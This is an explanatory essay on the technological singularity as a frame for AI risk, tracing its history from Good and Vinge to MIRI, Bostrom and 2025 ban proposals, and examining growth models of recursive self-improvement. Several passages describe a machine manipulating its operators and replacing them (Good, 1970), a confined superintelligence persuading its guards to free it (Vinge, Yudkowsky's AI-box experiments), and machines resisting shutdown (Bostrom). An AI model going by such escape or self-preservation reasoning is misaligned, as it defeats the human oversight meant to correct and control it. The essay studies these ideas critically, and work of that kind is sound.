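# The technological singularity as a frame for AI risk, and the critics of dystopian stories about AI

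## What is the technological singularity, and what is a frame?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress, driven by machine intelligence, goes beyond what people can predict or control. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors took up the idea in the middle of the 20th century, and computer scientists, philosophers and economists took it up later. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described its best-known version, which he called an intelligence explosion. In this version, people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, that machine designs a better one still, and the process repeats. Some writers expect the singularity to end disease and scarcity, others expect it to end humanity, and many doubt that it will happen at all. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies said that the singularity had begun.

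The singularity is both a forecast and what scholars of communication call a frame, a way of presenting AI to the public. Critics sometimes attack the forecast and sometimes the frame, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

Five terms recur in the debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which an AI system does the research that produces its more capable successor. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual argument for danger, AGI leads through recursive self-improvement to superintelligence, the superintelligence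 turns out to be misaligned, and the result is an existential risk, though a person can accept any of these steps and doubt the next.

Terms for levels of AI ability are less precise than they seem. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from the Sapience Project, a London think tank, noted that textbooks tend to define AI by whatever problems are considered hard at the time. In the 1970s these included chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but neither counted after computers won at them. IQ tests don't help much, because a single score misses creative, strategic and social ability even in people. Two experts can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

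### Growth that becomes infinite

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. For example, the function 1/(T − t) grows without limit as the time t approaches the date T, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. Exponential growth, which people usually have in mind when they talk about runaway technology, has no singularity, because the quantity remains finite on every date, however large it gets.

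An exponential quantity N follows the equation dN/dt = rN, so it grows by a fixed percentage each year and every doubling takes the same time. A hyperbolic quantity, which is proportional to 1/(T − t), follows dN/dt = N²/C, where C is a constant. Its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares two quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 after 50 years.

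| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | no finite value |

After year 50 the hyperbolic quantity doubles in 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, with infinitely many doublings before year 100. The exponential quantity passes 1,000 only around year 500. For the first 50 years the two are hard to tell apart (the exponential is even slightly ahead), which matters for anyone trying to predict a singularity from current trends. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) presents a model in which AI development alone produces a hyperbolic blow-up, and describes today's exponential trends as fully consistent with it. Those trends are equally consistent with growth that stays exponential.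 The paper notes that Good offered no explicit model of this kind.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population data and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. Yakovenko (2025) repeated the exercise with current figures in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. From 1700 to 2000, population closely followed a hyperbola with a singularity in 2030. After 2000 the data diverge from the curve, and Yakovenko expects population to peak at about 8.2 billion around 2030 and then decline.

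Economic output has stayed closer to its curve. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a model with random shocks to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the model, output goes to infinity in a median year of 2047, give or take 16 years. Along the simple fitted curve, output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Roodman does not believe these numbers. He finds it paradoxical that the best statistical description he knows of the past projects an impossible future, and he points out that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. The technical paper (Roodman 2026) concludes more modestly that the world system may be less stable than the last two centuries of growth suggest. *Finite-time singularity in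 the dynamics of the world population*, by Johansen and Sornette, fitted a common singularity for population and output at 2052, plus or minus ten years, and interpreted it as an abrupt change to a new regime.

That reading seems about right. An equation that gives infinity for something that cannot be infinite will stop applying before the date it predicts, and it contains no information about what comes next. In the case of population, growth slowed. The curves also describe people and money, not AI specifically, so even a perfect fit would be weak evidence about AI.

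### Three meanings of one word

People mean quite different things by "the technological singularity", though few mean that anything literally becomes infinite. Eden traces the metaphor to black holes, which have a boundary, the event horizon, past which an outside observer cannot see. In 2007, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses of the term into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, and for each he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

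- Accelerating change: technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which a forecaster can date future inventions fairly precisely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil does this, and puts human-level AI at 2029 and the singularity at 2045.
- Event horizon: technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, a person must play as well as Deep Blue. Yudkowsky credits this view to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.
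- Intelligence explosion: intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence appears. Yudkowsky lists Good and himself here.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extrapolates Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) to 2099, well after smarter-than-human AI arrives. This person is predicting what superhuman minds will build, which Vinge says nobody can do. They also assume that progress will stay on a curve set by human engineers, even though an intelligence explosion would have replaced those engineers with minds running at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil's method has both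 problems because he extends his curves past the point where Vinge says prediction stops.

Yudkowsky gives no example of a clash between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but one is the claim that smarter minds would design still smarter minds. This is a prediction about their behavior, which the event horizon rules out. A defender can reply that a spectator who cannot guess Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. I think this reply would satisfy most people, but it gives up the claim that smarter minds are absolutely unpredictable.

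It also matters for the warnings, because anyone who says that a superintelligence would probably kill people is predicting what happens beyond the horizon.

Public use of the word still mixes all three. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism* reports that he also described AI progress as an exponential curve with no single tipping point. Such a curve has no singularity in the mathematical sense. In a 2025 essay, Altman had written that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started", combining Vinge's image with the vocabulary of the intelligence explosion. It is hard to say what observation would disprove such claims.

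Eden found that careful accounts of the singularity share three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson is one exception. He accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the singularity above earlier leaps in complexity. Eden also separates two scenarios that journalists often confuse. Writers tend to present the first, in which machines become superintelligent, as a catastrophe, and the second, in which people enhance their own minds, as salvation.

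### Frames and forecasts

The standard definition of a frame comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame something is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A text need not contain all four. His example is the cold war frame in American news. Reporters picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended US support for the other side.

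Entman's four parts fit AI easily, though he did not write about it. The table applies them to the singularity as a danger and to a frame centred on present harms, the damage AI systems already do.

| Part of the frame | The singularity as a danger | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | People may permanently lose control of systems more capable than they are | AI systems already harm people through biased decisions, surveillance, lost work and fraud |
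| Cause | Recursive self-improvement combined with misalignment | Organisations that deploy faulty or intrusive systems under weak rules |
| Moral judgement | Building what nobody can control is reckless | Making people with little power bear the costs is unjust |
| Remedy | Research on alignment, and limits on the most capable systems | Audits, legal liability, and protection for workers and citizens |

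Entman argued that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Someone who talks only about losing control of a superintelligence can easily leave out who owns the systems and who profits from them, while someone focused only on present harms can leave out what much more capable systems might do. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas.

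Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how a frame differs from a forecast. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent chose it, so the wording reversed the majority's choice even though the forecast was the same.

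The singularity can be framed in different ways. Kurzweil and the people who fear extinction may expect superintelligence in the same decade, but they disagree about which problem matters most. Seeing the problem as disease and death leads to the conclusion that we should build superintelligence sooner, while seeing it as loss of control leads to the conclusion that we should slow down.

So a forecast can fail while its frame remains useful. In 1965, I. J. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the 20th century, and he was wrong. But AI safety researchers today work on the problem he raised of whether people could keep such a machine under control. A correct forecast can also come with a misleading frame. Suppose someone correctly predicts that AI will displace half of all office workers by 2035, and presents "the technology" as the cause and retraining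 as the remedy. That frame would mislead if employers had other options and tax rules rewarded them for cutting staff.

If a forecast is stated clearly enough, events can show whether it was right. Frames are harder to judge because, as Entman observed, people would first have to agree on which one is most accurate, fair and complete. A critic can therefore show that a frame serves somebody's interests without showing that the forecast is false, and a frame can still be a poor one after a run of accurate forecasts.

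### The singularity of films and the singularity of scholars

Eden complained in 2016 that much of the public argument concerned the wrong singularity. In films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, hostile machines turn on humanity and hunt or enslave it. Eden says that nearly all scholarly accounts reject this plot because it assumes that a machine would spontaneously acquire human traits such as malice. In the scholarly hypotheses, the danger is that machines would be indifferent to people, much as people hunted the sea mink to extinction without hating it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence that converts the Earth into paperclip factories because its programmers mistakenly gave it the top goal of making paperclips.

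In Entman's terms, the film and the hypothesis share a problem but differ on its cause, and therefore on its remedy. People can only fight or flee a malevolent machine, but they might make an indifferent one safe by getting its goals right before they switch it on. Eden found that critics often rebutted the film plot and attributed it to writers who had disowned it.

Eden is right that rebutting *The Terminator* does not answer Bostrom's argument, but singularity hypotheses and dystopian stories are less distinct than he suggests. He co-edited the main collection on which he relies, and he reserves the term "singularity hypotheses" for accounts he considers scientifically and philosophically informed, so his definition partly guarantees his conclusion. The paperclip example is also a dystopian narrative in the ordinary sense of a story in which AI ruins, dominates or ends human society. Eden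 himself recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* as a better fable than *The Terminator*, but a reader may well come away from either with much the same fear, whichever mechanism the author had in mind.

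## How did the singularity become a story about danger?

The first known use of "singularity" for technological change is in one sentence of an obituary, and that sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. They discussed how technology and human life were changing ever faster, so that history seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Ulam doesn't make clear which of them chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft in haste to meet a deadline, so it is probably unwise to read too much into the phrasing.

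This is barely a frame in Entman's terms, because it has a cause (accelerating technology) and perhaps a problem, but no moral judgement or remedy. Over the next seven decades, other writers supplied the missing parts and then replaced them several times.

In lectures in 1949, von Neumann argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only produce simpler ones, while above that level each could produce others more capable than itself, a process he called potentially "explosive". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, includes the passage. Ulam's sentence does not connect those automata to the singularity.

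### Good's proviso

Good connected machines with runaway progress, though he never used the word "singularity". He had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and he wrote his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), at the height of the Cold War. It begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The first complete frame for the intelligence explosion was therefore hopeful, because Good presented the machine as a way for humanity to survive.

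In the paper's most quoted passage, Good concluded that, because of the intelligence explosion, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book on AI risk, Barrat points out that people who quote this passage nearly always leave out the opening sentence and the proviso. The shortened version reads as a neutral prediction, but the full passage describes a rather strange gamble, because people would learn how to control the machine only if it was already cooperative enough to tell them.

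Good had considered the danger before 1965. In 1959 he wrote, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he explained why being ready to cut the power would not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and favour older men who did not fear for their jobs. It could then replace them with robots and have anyone who objected ridiculed or imprisoned. He concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians, and wanted an association to study the question.

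The fear of being replaced by machines was much older than this. Muehlhauser's timeline starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 proposed destroying every machine before machines became the superior race. It includes a 1947 story by Jack Williamson in which robots built to protect people interfere with everything they do and lobotomise those who resist, an early picture of misalignment without malice. In 1951 Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. By 1970, a reader could find every part of the modern danger frame in print. But Entman defines framing by what a text makes salient, and the danger took up only half a sentence in Good's most famous paper.

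Good later gave the danger more weight. In a short third-person autobiography, written in 1998 for an award from a society of computer engineers, he said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Barrat, who got the document from Good's former assistant, presents this as a surprising change of heart, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959 and seems to have come to think it more likely. During the Cold War he had seen rivalry between states as a reason to build the machine, but by 1998 he thought it made building the machine unavoidable.

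### Vinge's event that nobody can prevent

Vernor Vinge joined Good's argument to the word "singularity". In a short essay for *Omni* magazine in 1983, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. The problem then was mainly that nobody could see past the transition, which bothered science-fiction writers in particular. Three years later, in the afterword to a novel, he wrote that the singularity was very unlikely to simply make the human race vanish.

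Vinge's second essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), was darker. He wrote it for a symposium sponsored by NASA, and predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He criticised Good for not pursuing the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The criticism is fair to the 1965 passage but not to Good's other writings.

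Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress could level off before anything "woke up". But if the singularity was possible, he thought it would come, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances only ensures that somebody else makes them first. This argument attributed the singularity to competition among people rather than the ingenuity of machine designers, and it ruled out prohibition as a remedy.

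Vinge then considered a proposal by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler to confine superhuman machines behind physical barriers or rules and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. He had little doubt that, with some years to plan, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He argued that built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, and competition would favour the unrestricted one.

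The first of these arguments rests on intuition, since it assumes that an AI with enough time to think will always find a way to persuade its guards. Yudkowsky later tried something like this with people. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he played a confined AI in two experiments in 2002, each with a volunteer gatekeeper, and both gatekeepers let him out. The experiments are weak evidence, because Yudkowsky kept the transcripts private and, by his own account, lost two later rounds. But they do suggest that a guard who is allowed to talk to the prisoner is not a very reliable barrier.

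Vinge had ruled out prevention and confinement, but he thought people could still influence the conditions in which the singularity began. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence, through better interfaces and networks, would be safer than building AI. He was not sure, because enhanced individuals could form a sinister elite, and humans have an evolved taste for deadly competition that a machine designed from scratch might lack.

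He listed extinction as one possible outcome, and he did not think it was necessarily the most frightening. But he declined to say whether the singularity would be bad, a moral judgement that a danger frame normally includes. He wrote that good and evil are ideas for separate minds with narrow channels between them, and that they may not fit minds that can be copied and merged. The 1993 essay describes a serious problem with a clear cause but offers hardly any remedy.

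### One forecast, hoped for and feared

Other writers shared Vinge's expectations and welcomed them. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" in his 1988 book of that title, and regarded them as humanity's descendants. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", because machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition. But Moravec thought people had very little choice about building them, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun would destroy a culture that stayed small, and a bigger and more capable culture had a better chance of surviving.

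Moravec's reasoning is close to Good's in 1965, but Moravec wanted "our culture" to survive, even if machines continued it after people were gone, while Good wanted people themselves to survive. Whether Moravec's outcome is a rescue or a catastrophe depends on whether one accepts the comparison of machines to children, and no forecast can settle that. Kurzweil avoided the choice by predicting that people would merge with their machines, so nobody would be replaced.

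Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, took the same predictions as a warning. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" appeared in *Wired* in April 2000. Joy wrote that his alarm began with a conversation with Kurzweil and an early copy of one of Kurzweil's books, and grew when he read Moravec. He believed their forecasts but objected to how calmly they described the result.

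Joy changed the problem, the cause and the remedy in this frame. Good had worried about a disobedient machine, but Joy worried that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could all make copies of themselves, so one mistake or attack could spread without limit. AI was only one of his three threats. He saw the cause as the spread of knowledge, because nuclear weapons need rare materials and large facilities, while a small group might be able to use these technologies with information alone. His remedy, which he called relinquishment, was for people to decide not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge.

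Vinge had already given the main objection to relinquishment, that rivals would carry on. Joy replied by pointing to the international agreements to give up biological and chemical weapons. They are not a close match, because those weapons have few civilian uses, while nearly every step towards more capable machines can be profitable. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that broad bans would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. He favoured narrow limits on the most dangerous techniques and faster work on defences, modelled on antivirus software. Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, therefore accepted part of the problem Joy described and disagreed with him mostly about the remedy.

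### The institute that set out to cause a singularity

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, three months after Joy's essay. It is now one of the oldest organisations working on extinction risk from AI, but it started with a very different purpose. In spring 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term aim was "to directly implement the Singularity". The institute planned to design and teach a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself, which would become the first AI to surpass humans.

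Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes an organisation that was founded to accelerate AI and turned to managing its risks in 2005. The institute's early documents show that it was concerned with both speed and safety almost from the start. The same 2001 announcement lists "Friendly AI", meaning goal systems designed for benevolence, among its subjects, and reports that the institute was starting to promote the idea to other AI projects. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which the institute published in June of that year, describes the design features a benevolent AI would need. According to Timelines Wiki, the institute's US tax forms from 2000 to 2006 gave its mission as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". For several years, therefore, the institute intended to achieve both speed and safety by building the AI itself.

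The story first changed when Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Timelines Wiki places this "naturalistic awakening" between 2000 and 2003. The new belief can leave the forecast of an intelligence explosion unchanged while changing how people should respond to it. If greater intelligence brings better values, delay means more deaths, and the responsible course is to hurry. If it doesn't, an institute that builds a seed AI before it knows how to specify the goals may cause a disaster.

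The institute also tried to interest the public in the idea. From 2006 to 2012 it ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for AI researchers, futurists and interested members of the public that included both hopeful and fearful views of the singularity. The speakers at the first one, at Stanford University, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a critic of human enhancement.

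That arrangement ended in December 2012, when Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, acquired the Summit. The institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 30 January 2013, although Timelines Wiki dates the change to 2012. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) added that researchers had told the institute that they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that an organisation's activities may change. The new name also suited a shift towards technical research, since the institute had already passed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation. When the new website opened in February, MIRI (2013) called this shift a move away from "movement-building".

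The immediate reason for renaming the institute was an agreement about a brand. The announcement contains no criticism of the singularity as an idea, and the stated reasons don't support treating the new name as a renunciation of it. In the announcement, the institute gave its mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" and said this remained the same. But the mission had changed a good deal since the tax forms of 2000 to 2006. The early mission was for the institute to create the AI itself, while the later one is compatible with somebody else creating it.

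MIRI, which was founded to bring about the singularity, has since changed its preferred remedy again and now campaigns to prevent people from building superintelligence. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued publicly for halting the development of advanced AI, and the following year MIRI started a research team on AI governance.

### Why Bostrom dropped the word

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other book to make the risk respectable among academics and in the technology industry, but it largely avoided the word "singularity". Bostrom explained early in the book that people had used the term in too many confused senses, and that it had picked up an almost religious aura of technological utopia. Most of those meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he preferred more exact words. He kept the idea of an intelligence explosion and devoted a chapter to how fast one might proceed.

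Bostrom's argument needed only three claims: that machines might one day greatly exceed human intelligence, that a machine could be intelligent without having good goals, and that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to acquire resources and resist being switched off. Readers no longer had to accept Kurzweil's curves, Vinge's horizon or a predicted date. Bostrom's book, in effect an expansion of Good's proviso, proposed solving what he called the control problem before anyone built such a machine.

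The new vocabulary also made different remedies easier to discuss, although Bostrom did not give this as a reason. Vinge had described the singularity as an event that would arrive whatever governments did. Particular people build a superintelligence, so it makes sense to ask who may build it, under what conditions, and whether they should be allowed to at all.

### From research problem to call for a ban

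The physicist Stephen Hawking took the warning to a general audience in 2014. In a newspaper article that May, written with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, he said that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. The article still credited Good with the idea of self-improving machines and Vinge with the word "singularity". Despite the severity of its warning, it mainly asked for more serious research. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Early in 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, of which $1.5 million was to support a centre led by Bostrom.

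In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter about AI development. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they would not. Musk, Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The letter's concerns went beyond an intelligence explosion. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with untruth, whether they should automate all jobs, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them. It blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. This was the competition Vinge had described, now between companies, but the letter drew the opposite conclusion from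 it and proposed a collective halt. The leading companies did not pause.

Two months later another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, signed it, and so did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As a frame, it has almost as little detail as Ulam's sentence, though it fills in different parts. It gives a problem and ranks its importance, but leaves out how AI would cause extinction and what anyone should do. This is probably why so many people could sign it, since a researcher who wanted to halt development and an executive who wanted to continue it under supervision could both agree with it.

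Governments took up part of this language within the year. In November 2023 the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Good and Turing had worked. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

In 2025 the proposed remedy became a ban. In September, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt. In October the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Prince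 Harry. The requirement for public support was new. Good, Vinge and Bostrom had mostly asked whether people could control the machine, but under the statement's terms even a provably safe superintelligence would need the public's consent.

None of these 2023 and 2025 texts uses the word "singularity". Company heads brought the word back in 2026 to announce that the singularity had begun. The October statement does not answer Vinge's 1993 argument, because it does not explain how countries that agreed to a ban would stop one that refused.

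## Could self-improving AI accelerate without limit, and has it begun to?

The intelligence explosion is the easiest of the three meanings of "singularity" to check against evidence, because it depends on a definite mechanism in which AI does AI research and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Whether this could happen depends on how research works. AI companies control most of the measurements needed to tell whether it has begun, and hardly any of these measurements existed before 2026.

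### The argument, premise by premise

Good gave the argument in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set it out so that a critic can see exactly what to deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

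1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. Vinge had argued that no ban could hold, but Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with a successful one. The timing is loose too, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

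Chalmers supports the first premise in two ways. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. Objections about consciousness or real understanding don't affect this part of the argument, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

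The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Neither is brain simulation, because a more exact copy of a brain is no smarter. A learning algorithm probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so this premise seems easier to accept now than in 2010.

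Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers. For the argument to work, the machine must also be proportionately better at designing machines, so that it can build a successor with a similar lead over itself, and so on. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and names three ways it might fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10 percent gain yields only 5 percent in the next generation and 2.5 percent in the one after. In that case each machine would still improve on the last, but none would ever be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original designers.

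The argument also doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some ability that helps a system build successors with more of it, and Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate. Other abilities will then explode only if they increase along with programming ability, which he finds more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

### A simple model of machines doing research

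The proportionality thesis becomes easier to examine in a model that economists already use for research in general. Let A be the capability of AI systems and R the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^(1−β)

where c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress, and if it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. With β = 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount each month, which is an ever smaller percentage of what already exists. The economist Charles Jones published a model of this kind in 1995.

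While people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, R rises with AI capability A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ exceeds β, stays constant if the two are equal, and falls if β is larger. The table uses β = 1 and a first doubling time of 6 months.

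| | λ = 1.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 20.9 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| All doublings together | 46 months | no limit | no limit |

With λ = 1.2, infinitely many doublings follow the tenth within a year, and the equation gives infinity about 46 months after the start. Like the fitted curves for population and output, the model must fail before it reaches infinity. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near it. A process that stops there could therefore still go far beyond human ability.

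Even in the right-hand column, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take only about ten years. The columns are also hard to tell apart early on, because the first two doublings take a total of 11.2, 12 or 12.9 months, and nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to distinguish those figures with confidence.

### Do ideas run out faster than machines improve?

The oldest objection to an intelligence explosion is that research gets harder. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about something as intricate as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, so progress slows. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be that complicated because it has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression.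 Both sides focused mostly on the brain, but AI has since become far more capable without engineers understanding how the brain works. This undermines Allen and Greaves's main example, though a similar brake could still operate in AI research.

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis argued that natural growth which looks exponential is really the lower part of an S-curve, which later levels off. Kurzweil's answer is that when one technology levels off, a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so a series of S-curves can look exponential for a very long time. World population supports Modis's argument, because its yearly growth rate peaked at about 2 percent in the 1960s and has fallen since. But we can't tell when a curve will level off just from knowing that it must, and AI that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would still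 justify most of the worry.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad argues that the singularity hypothesis carries a heavy burden of proof because it requires growth to accelerate through many generations of machines, and that its defenders haven't met that burden.

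But the evidence from chips also supports the other side. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. In the model's terms, β was above zero but only about a fifth of λ. New ideas did become harder to find, but not nearly hard enough to prevent an explosion if the chips had been doing the research. A sceptic therefore has to show that returns diminish faster than research effort grows.

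Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess. How much this matters depends on the scale used to measure the gains, and Chalmers concedes that any measure of intelligence has this problem. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Chalmers replies to the objection about diminishing returns that small differences in design ability can have very large results. Turing, for example, was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, but he helped invent the computer. However, one such jump is weak evidence about a long series of them.

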